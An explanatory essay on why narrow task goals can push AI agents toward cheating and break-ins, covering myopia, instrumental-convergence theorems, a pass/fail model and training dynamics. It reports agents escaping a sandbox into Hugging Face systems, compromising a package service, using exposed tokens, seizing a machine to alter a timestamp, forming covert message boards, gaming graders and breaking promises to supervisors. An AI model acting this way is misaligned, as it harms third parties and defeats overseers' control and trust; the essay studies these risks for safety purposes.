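# How narrow task goals lead AI agents to wide-ranging harmful actions

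## Bounded goals, instrumental actions and the meanings of myopia

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, looking at what happened and acting again. Most agents in 2026 consist of a large language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or search the web. People mostly give them small goals, such as repairing a program, booking a flight or passing a test. These are bounded objectives, meaning that a limited result, reached within a limited time, satisfies them completely. But a bounded objective does not necessarily limit an agent's actions, and an agent whose only goal is to pass a test may still use stolen passwords or other people's computers, even when these have no obvious connection to the test.

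In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Roughly 700 agents took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

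### A test and its parts

Suppose a developer tests how well an agent repairs software by asking it to fix a short program that sorts dates but mishandles leap years. A grader then scores the work. Here the grader is a second program that runs the repaired version on ten lists of dates and counts how many it sorts correctly, but in other tests it is a language model or a person. An episode is one run of the task, from the first instruction to the final score. This one might last ten minutes, but others last days.

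The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that restrict which code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. The isolation is not always total, because agents need things from outside. For example, OpenAI's agents could fetch software packages through an internal service even during tasks where the company had turned off internet access.

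Developers use the same arrangement to measure an agent and to train it. In training by reinforcement learning, the developer turns the score into a reward, a number that a learning procedure uses to adjust the model so that whatever the agent did before a high reward becomes more likely. In a pure evaluation, nobody adjusts the model afterwards, but an agent trained on thousands of scored episodes may well still aim for a high score.

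Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. The date-sorting agent could find the ten lists and write a program that recognises each of them and prints a stored answer. That program would score ten out of ten without being able to sort dates. OpenAI describes an older case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course.

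Neither of these agents has acted outside its own test. But if the ten lists were on a machine that the agent had no permission to open, opening that machine would help with the score just as editing the program does. It would be an instrumental action, which an agent takes because it helps with the goal and not because it is the goal. It would also be an out-of-scope action, which the rules forbid or the instructions do not authorise. Nothing in the goal "ten out of ten" distinguishes opening the machine without permission from editing the program.

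### Limits on time, result, effort and means

People who call a task small usually assume limits on how long it matters, how much of a result they want, how much work it deserves and what the agent may do to complete it. An agent's goal can include only some of these limits.

Suppose the date-sorting agent's goal is bounded in time, so that it cares about nothing that happens after the hour is up. Within the hour, it can still use a password that an engineer left in a shared folder to open the grader's files and read the expected answers. The engineer deals with the breach the following week. The short horizon removes the agent's reasons to prepare for next week, along with any reason to care how its actions will affect other people then.

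Limiting the result an agent aims for does not help either. If its goal is ten passes and an eleventh has no value to it, the agent can fully achieve that goal by altering the grader to report ten passes whatever the program does.

Limiting an agent's effort has mixed effects. An agent that will use at most twenty commands can't carry out a break-in that needs a thousand. But if an honest repair takes fifteen commands and copying the answers takes two, an agent that prefers less work will copy the answers.

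Only a limit on means, such as allowing the agent to edit the files in one folder and touch nothing else, excludes all of this. An agent can have such a limit even when its goal is unbounded, for example if the goal is to keep finding as many errors in that folder as possible, with no stopping point.

A developer can limit the means an agent uses by writing the limit into its instructions, building it into the sandbox, or trying to train the agent to care about it. The choice matters because an agent can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile. The machine may know that its makers meant happiness and still set to work on facial muscles. A reader of the guide objected that a machine able to understand "make ten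 paperclips" can equally understand "and leave the rest of the world alone". The language models of 2026 can largely understand such limits, but that does not settle whether they will act on them.

### Myopic training, myopic goals and narrow tasks

Writers on AI use "myopia", or short-sightedness, to describe both a way of training and a kind of goal. Both are easy to confuse with the narrowness of a task, which is a feature of the request. Training is myopic if it never reinforces an action for what happens after a short horizon. An agent's goal is myopic if it gives no weight to anything after the current step or episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a forum post on what short-sighted agents could contribute to safety, uses "reward" for what the training environment provides and "utility" for what the agent itself is trying to maximise. According to the post, myopic training might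 produce a myopic thinker but does not guarantee one.

Suppose the developer scores the date-sorting agent after every edit and never lets later events change the score. This rewards good edits, whatever the agent's reason for making them. A reward-seeker, an agent that wants a high score on the current episode for its own sake, will make good edits. So will a schemer, which behaves well for now in order to gain power for long-term goals. Both earn the same scores, so training on the scores alone can't distinguish between them. Short episodes can even teach long-range planning. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, even when the episodes are short. An example would be asking a model for the first move of a ten-year business plan and scoring the reply within a minute.

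The inference also fails in the other direction. An agent rewarded only for finishing a repair, hundreds of steps after starting it, might learn only a habit of making the next check pass, if that habit usually led to finished repairs.

A narrow task does not determine whether the training or the agent is myopic. Fixing one stubborn error can take days, and if the developer rewards only the final outcome, training reinforces the agent's early actions for a result that came days later. The agent may also have aims that extend far beyond the repair. Conversely, a task can be broad even when the agent cares only about its current answer and that answer is scored immediately, as when someone asks it how to rebuild a country's power grid.

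Whether a goal is bounded is also separate from whether it is myopic. "Deliver this letter in ten years' time" is bounded, because one delivery satisfies it, but it gives an agent a reason to stay in operation for ten years. "Get the highest score you can in the next minute" is myopic but unbounded, because no particular score satisfies it.

How myopic an agent has to be is a further question, and some notation helps with it. Demski (2019), in *Defining Myopia*, describes an agent by the weight w(n, i) that its decision at step n gives to the reward at step i. The decision aims to maximize the sum of w(n, i) × reward(i) over all steps. Under what Demski calls absolute myopia, w(n, i) is 1 if i = n and 0 otherwise. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 if both steps are in the same episode and 0 otherwise. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between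 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the weight is γ raised to the power i − n. For a decision at step 10 of an episode that runs from step 1 to step 100, the weights are as follows.

| | Reward at step 10 | At step 11 | At step 100, the end of the episode | At step 101, in the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodic myopia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00008 | 0.00007 |
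| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent with episodic myopia cares as much about the end of the episode as about the present step. At step 10 it has reason to prepare for step 100, and if the episode lasts four days, its plan may span all four. Discounting, by contrast, sets no cutoff at the end of the episode. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives the first step of the next episode almost the same weight as the last step of this one.

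Myopia has no settled definition. Demski proposed calling a set of reward weights myopic when an agent's successive decisions do not all serve the same weighted total. Absolute myopia qualifies because the agent ignores the reward at step 11 when it acts at step 10, then cares only about that reward when it reaches step 11. Exponential discounting does not qualify, however steep it is. Demski later commented that any definition, including those in the post, was probably too hasty.

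### Where the two ideas came from

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) argues that harmless goals do not guarantee harmless AI systems. It describes tendencies that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a machine that plays chess. Most goals need resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so even the harmless goal of playing chess gives the machine a reason to break into computers and rob banks. However, chess has no obvious point at which a player is good enough. For a goal like passing ten checks out of ten, the claim that more resources lead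 to a better outcome needs a separate argument.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, "wants", when applied to a language model, describes the outcomes its actions tend towards and implies no feeling.

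Bostrom gives reasons both for and against expecting small goals to limit an agent's instrumental actions. His argument for self-preservation depends on the agent having a goal that "extends some way into the future". He also allows, in a note, that an agent with a very high discount rate would have little reason to invest in new technology. Another note, however, describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it could acquire more resources without giving anything up, it could go on doing so indefinitely to check and recheck that it had made 32. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the warning about goals that look self-limiting. *Superintelligence 12* suggests in reply that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should make long-term investments less valuable compared with direct work on the problem at hand.

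From 2019, writers on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum discussed whether short horizons might make AI safer. A reader of Demski's post traced the first use of "myopia" there to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question, not the long-term consequences. The idea appealed to them because an agent that cares about nothing after its answer has no reason to preserve itself or stockpile resources.

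*Open Problems with Myopia* applies the idea to deception. It describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode but takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for reward later, as does an agent that hides its aims during training so it can act on them afterwards. Agents that reliably press the button should therefore have no motive to deceive, but the post lists several ways this can fail, such as when an agent is uncertain which step it is in.

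All of this concerned sacrifices made now for the sake of later episodes. An agent that steals a password at ten o'clock to pass a test at eleven, in the same episode, makes no such sacrifice, so it could press the button every time and still steal the password. Hubinger, commenting on Demski's post, asked for something stricter than a short horizon, namely an objective that concerns only the agent's output and disregards the output's consequences. Such an agent would try to write a correct repair without considering the grader's verdict. A reply in the same thread pointed out that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by rating each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger answered that the rating must not depend on consequences at all. That condition is hard to meet in a job like repairing software, where people value the answer for what it does when it runs.

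## Why a bounded goal can favour far-reaching means

An agent that wants its repair to pass the test has to choose a plan for making it pass. A simple model shows when the agent will choose one that involves breaking into other people's computers.

### A model of passing and failing

If the agent receives a payoff of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected payoff of a plan is its chance of passing, and the agent picks the plan with the highest chance. If the agent is also reluctant to break rules, a plan that breaks them is worth its chance of passing minus a penalty c, which represents the strength of that reluctance. An agent with c = 0.10 will break a rule only if this raises its chance of passing by more than ten percentage points.

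Let p be the agent's chance of passing honestly. No plan can pass more than 100% of the time, so cheating can add at most 1 − p to that chance. If the date-sorting agent has p = 0.95, even a cheat that never fails adds only 0.05, so no cheat is worth it when c = 0.10.

Now suppose one of the ten stored answers is wrong. A program that sorts dates correctly will fail the test, so the agent's chance of passing honestly drops to 0.02. A cheat that works 30% of the time raises that chance by 0.28, well above 0.10, so the agent cheats. This change in behaviour comes only from the task, since the agent's goal and reluctance are the same as before.

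This makes good behaviour on easy tasks hard to interpret. When p = 0.95, an agent with c = 0.06 behaves like one with c = 0.90. A developer would need tasks with a low p, such as impossible ones, to tell them apart.

The agent can gain at most 1 − p, but that limit does not restrict the means it will use. Suppose that reading an unlocked file works 30% of the time and breaking into another company's servers works 60% of the time. If every breach of the rules carries the same penalty of 0.10, the file is worth 0.20 to the agent and the break-in is worth 0.50. The agent chooses the break-in because the penalty is no larger for a serious breach than for a minor one. Its choice changes only if the penalty grows with the harm. If the penalty for the break-in is 0.45, its value falls to 0.15 and the agent chooses the file.

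People seldom go to extremes for a small prize, partly because they have other uses for their time. An agent with a single task may have no other uses for its time. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Although a single proof would completely satisfy its goal, the machine might consume the Earth to build computers that search for one.

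Benson-Tilsen and Soares also offer a mathematical model in which an agent moves resources among the regions of a small universe for a fixed number of steps and cares only about the final state. An agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever they do enough good elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still take the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state can matter to it. Thorstad (2024) restates their theorem for this second case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

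The rule for cheating has the same form, with the people outside the test replacing the region. But the theorem sets no general ceiling on the gain, so a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed c. A pass is never worth more than 1, so an agent with c = 1 or more will never break a rule to pass, however unlikely it is to pass honestly. This is a real advantage of bounded goals, although it depends on the agent having that much reluctance.

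### Long detours and short horizons

So far the model has left out how long plans take. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps, the cheat is a 100-step detour, and c is zero for now. With a discount factor γ, a plan's value is its chance of passing multiplied by γ once for each step.

| | Honest plan: 2% chance, 10 steps | Detour: 30% chance, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
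| γ = 0.9 | 0.0070 | 0.000008 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour is worth six times as much as the honest plan. At γ = 0.9, the detour is worth almost nothing, so the agent makes the honest attempt even though it will almost certainly fail. The agent's preference switches at about γ = 0.97.

A short horizon restrains the agent here only because the detour takes longer than the horizon. When cheating is quick, a short horizon makes the agent more likely to cheat. Suppose an honest repair takes 50 steps and passes 95% of the time, while copying the answers takes 5 steps and works 30% of the time. An agent that does not discount future rewards will repair the program. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the repair is worth 0.005 and copying is worth 0.18, so the agent copies.

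Discounting can also weaken the agent's reluctance to break a rule. In the earlier example of a 100-step detour, with γ = 0.99 and c = 0.10, the detour is worth about 0.011 if the agent has to break a rule on the first step, less than the honest plan's 0.018. If the breach comes at step 50, discounting reduces its penalty to about 0.06 at the outset. The detour is then worth 0.049, so the agent starts it.

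An agent with episodic myopia loses nothing by taking a detour that fits inside the episode. Which detours fit depends on the agent's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures these abilities by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, so a detour that would take a person a day might take an agent a few hours.

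In November 2026, METR published new results in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's tests of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest how much cheating can raise a model's score on long tasks. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and roughly ten times as long when it counted cheating as success. The comparison is rough because METR considers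 estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, and because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating.

In the pass/fail model, greater ability raises p on a fair task, which leaves less to gain from cheating. If the task contains a mistake, p stays low however able the agent is, but a more able agent is more likely to cheat successfully.

### Why probable success may not be enough

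An agent that has probably passed can still improve its chances. Suppose the date-sorting agent has finished its repair and estimates that it has a 97% chance of passing. It still has a reason to reduce the remaining 3% chance of failure. Bostrom's paperclip-maker kept checking whether it had really made 32 paperclips for the same reason.

Suppose each further check halves the agent's doubt. The first check adds 0.015 to its chance of passing, the second 0.0075 and the third 0.00375. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that faces no penalty for checking never has a reason to stop. Even a penalty of 0.001 per check makes the agent submit its work after four checks. If checks carry no penalty but take one step each, and the agent discounts future reward at γ = 0.99, it makes only one check.

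Rechecking a program is harmless, but the agent may also be unsure about things outside the program, such as whether the grader will crash or whether an engineer will stop the run before the score is in. To reduce that doubt, it would have to inspect the grader, take control of the machine or keep the engineer away. An agent with c = 0 has a reason to do all of these things, even for a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, while one with c = 0.10 has no reason to do any of them, because removing all of its doubt would add only 0.03. Some proposed designs, such as satisficers and quantilizers, limit the search for ever higher odds. Satisficers accept any plan that is good enough, and quantilizers pick at random from the better plans.

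In a related result reported by Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found only a few general tendencies in agents whose desires are chosen at random. One was to leave less of the future to chance.

### What the theorems on power prove

The pass/fail model starts from a goal that we know. The best-known theorems about power concern agents whose goals we do not know. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each and always acts optimally. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

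POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent can get from state s. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent receives it whatever it does next. E is the average over possible rewards, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay for good or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

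The theorems count how many ways of assigning rewards favour each option. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one place it can settle and the right path leads to two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three places, and four of them put the 3 on the right, so most favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for cases where the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. An agent that is switched off cannot reach any other state, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

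These results depend on the discount factor. Some hold for every γ, but only in environments with exact symmetries that are hard to find. The result about shutdown applies to more environments but assumes γ = 1, which here means that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. If the two places on the right of the fork are 20 steps further away than the one on the left, an agent with γ = 0.99 still goes right in four cases out of six. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.9, always goes left, because even a reward of 3 on the right is worth less to it than a reward of 1 on the left.

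Turner and colleagues show that power changes smoothly with the discount factor γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of possible rewards, so seeking power can be a detour that is not worthwhile for most goals.

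The theorems assume that the agent finds the best plan, which real agents often fail to do. Turner and colleagues discuss an environment with five final states, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that does not know those two actions effectively has three options. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, learning the actions raises the agent's power from 3/4 to 5/6, even though the environment has not changed.

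The theorems cover goals that resemble passing a test, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. But an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future gives no weight to a reward that comes only once. To apply the shutdown theorem to a test, we have to treat "passed" as a state in which the agent keeps collecting reward. If the test ends with the agent switched off and a pass on record, that final state is the rewarded one, so the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off before the pass but not afterwards.

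*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that makes a series of choices, some followed by chance events, and ends up with one of a finite number of outcomes. The model has no rewards over time. At each point, the agent has access to a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. An agent with more power has access to a wider range of lotteries, which Tarsney defines precisely in four ways. The agent's preferences are random, with each outcome equally likely to be its favourite, no pattern of preferences ruled out, and practically no chance that it is indifferent between all outcomes.

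| Position A gives more power than position B if | An agent with random preferences |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | is more likely to choose A than B |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small change to it | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others, once some outcomes trade places | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
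| A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small change to it, once some outcomes trade places | is more likely to choose A than B |

The result in the second row supports the argument about certainty. Suppose that more computing power would let an agent shift the odds a little towards any outcome it chooses. An agent with any preferences at all has a reason to get that computing power, and will accept some small loss or risk to do so. For an agent whose goal is to pass a test, this reason disappears only when a pass is completely certain, and no agent can be completely certain about a grader that it does not control.

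Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival, assuming that an agent that survives could always do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it. This assumption is an idealisation. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI, however, Gallow found a tendency to keep options open but no reason to think that an agent with random desires would probably favour its own survival.

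Tarsney also proves that no definition of power that predicts what random agents will choose can rank every pair of positions. In a case with eight possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and make the other seven equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3/10 and leave the rest at 1/10 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 30% chance of success instead of about 14%. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants. An agent facing a hard test, with few ways to pass and many ways to fail, is closer to the second agent, so a broad ability to prevent bad results may be worth less to it than one specific piece of access.

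This limitation matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. A pass/fail agent has good prospects when p is high, and it then has little to gain from any amount of power.

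### From seeking power to catastrophe

Many writers use these ideas to argue that advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument conflates three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank, which would provide money useful for many of Thorstad's goals. Thorstad would not do it even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

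One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' results is that they mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals in general, so an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek it.

Another objection replaces the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless. If an intelligent agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour in the first place. This is a strong objection to the counting method, because the count depends on how finely the modeller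 divides up the world.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the agents that developers will build. There may be many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street and only one way to help her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would therefore favour harming her, but this does not make a decent person likely to do it. Thorstad adds that language models have a good grasp of morality. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. The reply shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do partway through a task it is failing.

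The objections to counting don't affect the pass/fail model, which makes no claim about most goals. If we know that an agent wants to pass a test, we only need to ask whether a given action raises its chance of passing by more than c. An agent also doesn't have to threaten humanity to do serious harm. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank, which in this model means that his c is larger than any benefit the money could bring. An agent without that reluctance has a reason to rob the bank.

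The model also gives some support to Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe. An agent compares each plan with its next-best plan, which may also be a cheat. If stealing a password gives a 99% chance of passing a test, no larger scheme can raise that chance by more than one percentage point. Trying to take over the world to pass the test would be slow and likely to fail, and would probably lower the agent's chances. So a bounded goal is more likely to lead to theft, deception and break-ins than to a bid for global control, although this is less reassuring if such a bid ever becomes easy and reliable.

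None of the theorems establishes how large c is in a real agent, or whether it grows with the harm an action would do. Thorstad points out that the designers of the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model could give a high weight to the region where people live. Developers of a language model can't set such a weight directly, so they have to instil the reluctance through training, much of which rewards the model for passing.

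## How training rewards going outside the task

Training on a task that contains a mistake favours agents with little reluctance to break rules. When one of the date-sorting test's stored answers is wrong, an agent willing to cheat passes far more often than one too reluctant to, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that led to the pass. Once the developer corrects the answer, both agents repair the program honestly and score the same, so training on the corrected test does not restore the reluctance that the faulty test reduced.

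### How one workaround becomes a habit

The process often begins when an agent can't finish a task in the permitted way because a tool is broken or a file is missing. An agent that gives up scores zero, while one that keeps looking may find a login that somebody forgot to remove and use it to finish the task. If the grader checks only the finished work, it gives the second agent a high score. Training then makes all of that agent's steps more likely, including using the login.

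Suppose no honest attempt at a task can pass, and the agent tries a workaround in 4% of its attempts. Half of the workarounds, at random, pass. If each round of training doubles the weight of the attempts that passed, workarounds have an average weight of 1.5 and honest attempts a weight of 1, so the odds of a workaround grow by half each round. If honest attempts instead pass 95% of the time, their average weight is 1.95, and workarounds die out.

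| Rounds of training | Workarounds on the impossible task | Workarounds on the fair task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.3% |

Some common training methods reinforce rare successes especially strongly. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, a single pass in eight attempts beats the average by 7/8, while each of seven passes in eight beats it by only 1/8. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone workaround on an impossible task seven times as strongly as an ordinary pass on an easy one.

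Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general formula for such changes. They give each possible episode a trait score s, which in this example is 1 if the episode contains a workaround and 0 if it does not. They write ω for the episode's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that is visible in the model's output, the average level T then changes by

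ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance of the two quantities, which is positive when episodes with the trait become more likely and the others less likely. In the first round on the impossible task, the covariance is 0.019, which is the rise from 4% to 5.9%. The formula is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

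A trait can spread in this way even if the developer never meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. But a trait that never appears cannot spread, because s is 0 in every episode and the covariance is therefore 0 too. Training can reinforce a break-in only after the agent has tried one, so a capable, persistent agent is more likely to learn the habit.

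*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four training games with built-in loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

A large number of fair tasks may not cancel out a few faulty ones, because an agent can learn to try the permitted route first and look for another only when that fails. This habit barely affects the agent's results on fair tasks and helps it pass more of the faulty ones, so training is unlikely to remove it. The habit also doesn't depend on the subject of the task, so it can carry over to any job in which the agent gets stuck.

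### Cases from OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes several such episodes from earlier training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents behind several Google Drive links. It could not open them without internet access, so the task was impossible, although OpenAI had not intended this. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet by compromising the internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the service.

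On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the package service asking for it. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the service, so this did not require a break-in. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. Another agent that needed the same file had internet access and searched Hugging Face for it, using a site user's access token that was exposed online.

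In the 8 May attempt, the agent explored without success. In two other cases the exploration worked, and the agent received a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could submit inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to where the hidden copy was stored, and copied the library into its submission.

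The other agent had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its test environment, with an "updated" time showing a particular date and hour. Neither the site's interface nor any other permitted tool could set that time. The agent searched its environment widely, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. The task required only one line of text and did not matter outside the test, but the reward reinforced taking over a computer to complete it.

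OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration mistakes and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. The internal research model that later drove most of the July attack was trained when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package service.

Some of the habits began with behaviour OpenAI wanted. It trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents working on separate tasks improvised communication channels when the tool was switched off, for example after one agent found notes that another had left in shared storage. OpenAI believes the models generalised from training in which collaboration was useful. The reward then reinforced the improvised collaboration too.

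### How common the behaviour became

After the incident, OpenAI searched past training runs for similar behaviour by reviewing the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write as they work. Cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the incident. Probing of infrastructure outside the task also rose over the charted part of one run. In another chart of a single run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

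The increase in cheating is harder to interpret than the other two. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts. Taking over a machine or passing data to an agent on another task is easier to classify as out of scope.

These trends fit the reinforcement mechanism, but they do not show how much of the increase it caused. Models also become more capable during training, so a later version might succeed at break-ins that an earlier one attempted and abandoned. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to compare the run with one with the faulty tasks repaired. OpenAI also chose runs that led to a model already known to have misbehaved, so those runs may not be typical. Reviews of a model's written reasoning can also miss actions the model doesn't explain.

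The individual cases are stronger evidence of the mechanism than the trends are, because in the library and timestamp tasks OpenAI identified both the out-of-scope action and the reward that followed it. The trends suggest that these cases were not isolated accidents.

### What the agent learns to want

An agent that took over a machine to change a timestamp may have learned to use one narrow trick, to finish tasks by any means, or to seek high scores. All three could earn the same reward in that episode. They would lead to different behavior if a developer fixed the flaw it exploited, or if the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted.

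*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested the last possibility by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether a program works.

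The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would show a gap in the opposite direction. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, which served as a control.

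Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can become suspicious of such claims or treat them as a test. Stating only the grader's preference would not have worked either, because a model might conclude that users wanted the same thing. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about the fictional law and inferred that the leadership must support it.

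Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Their responses to conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

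The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but cannot finish the work without it. One copy of the model had documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the work and a company leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the work.

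| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

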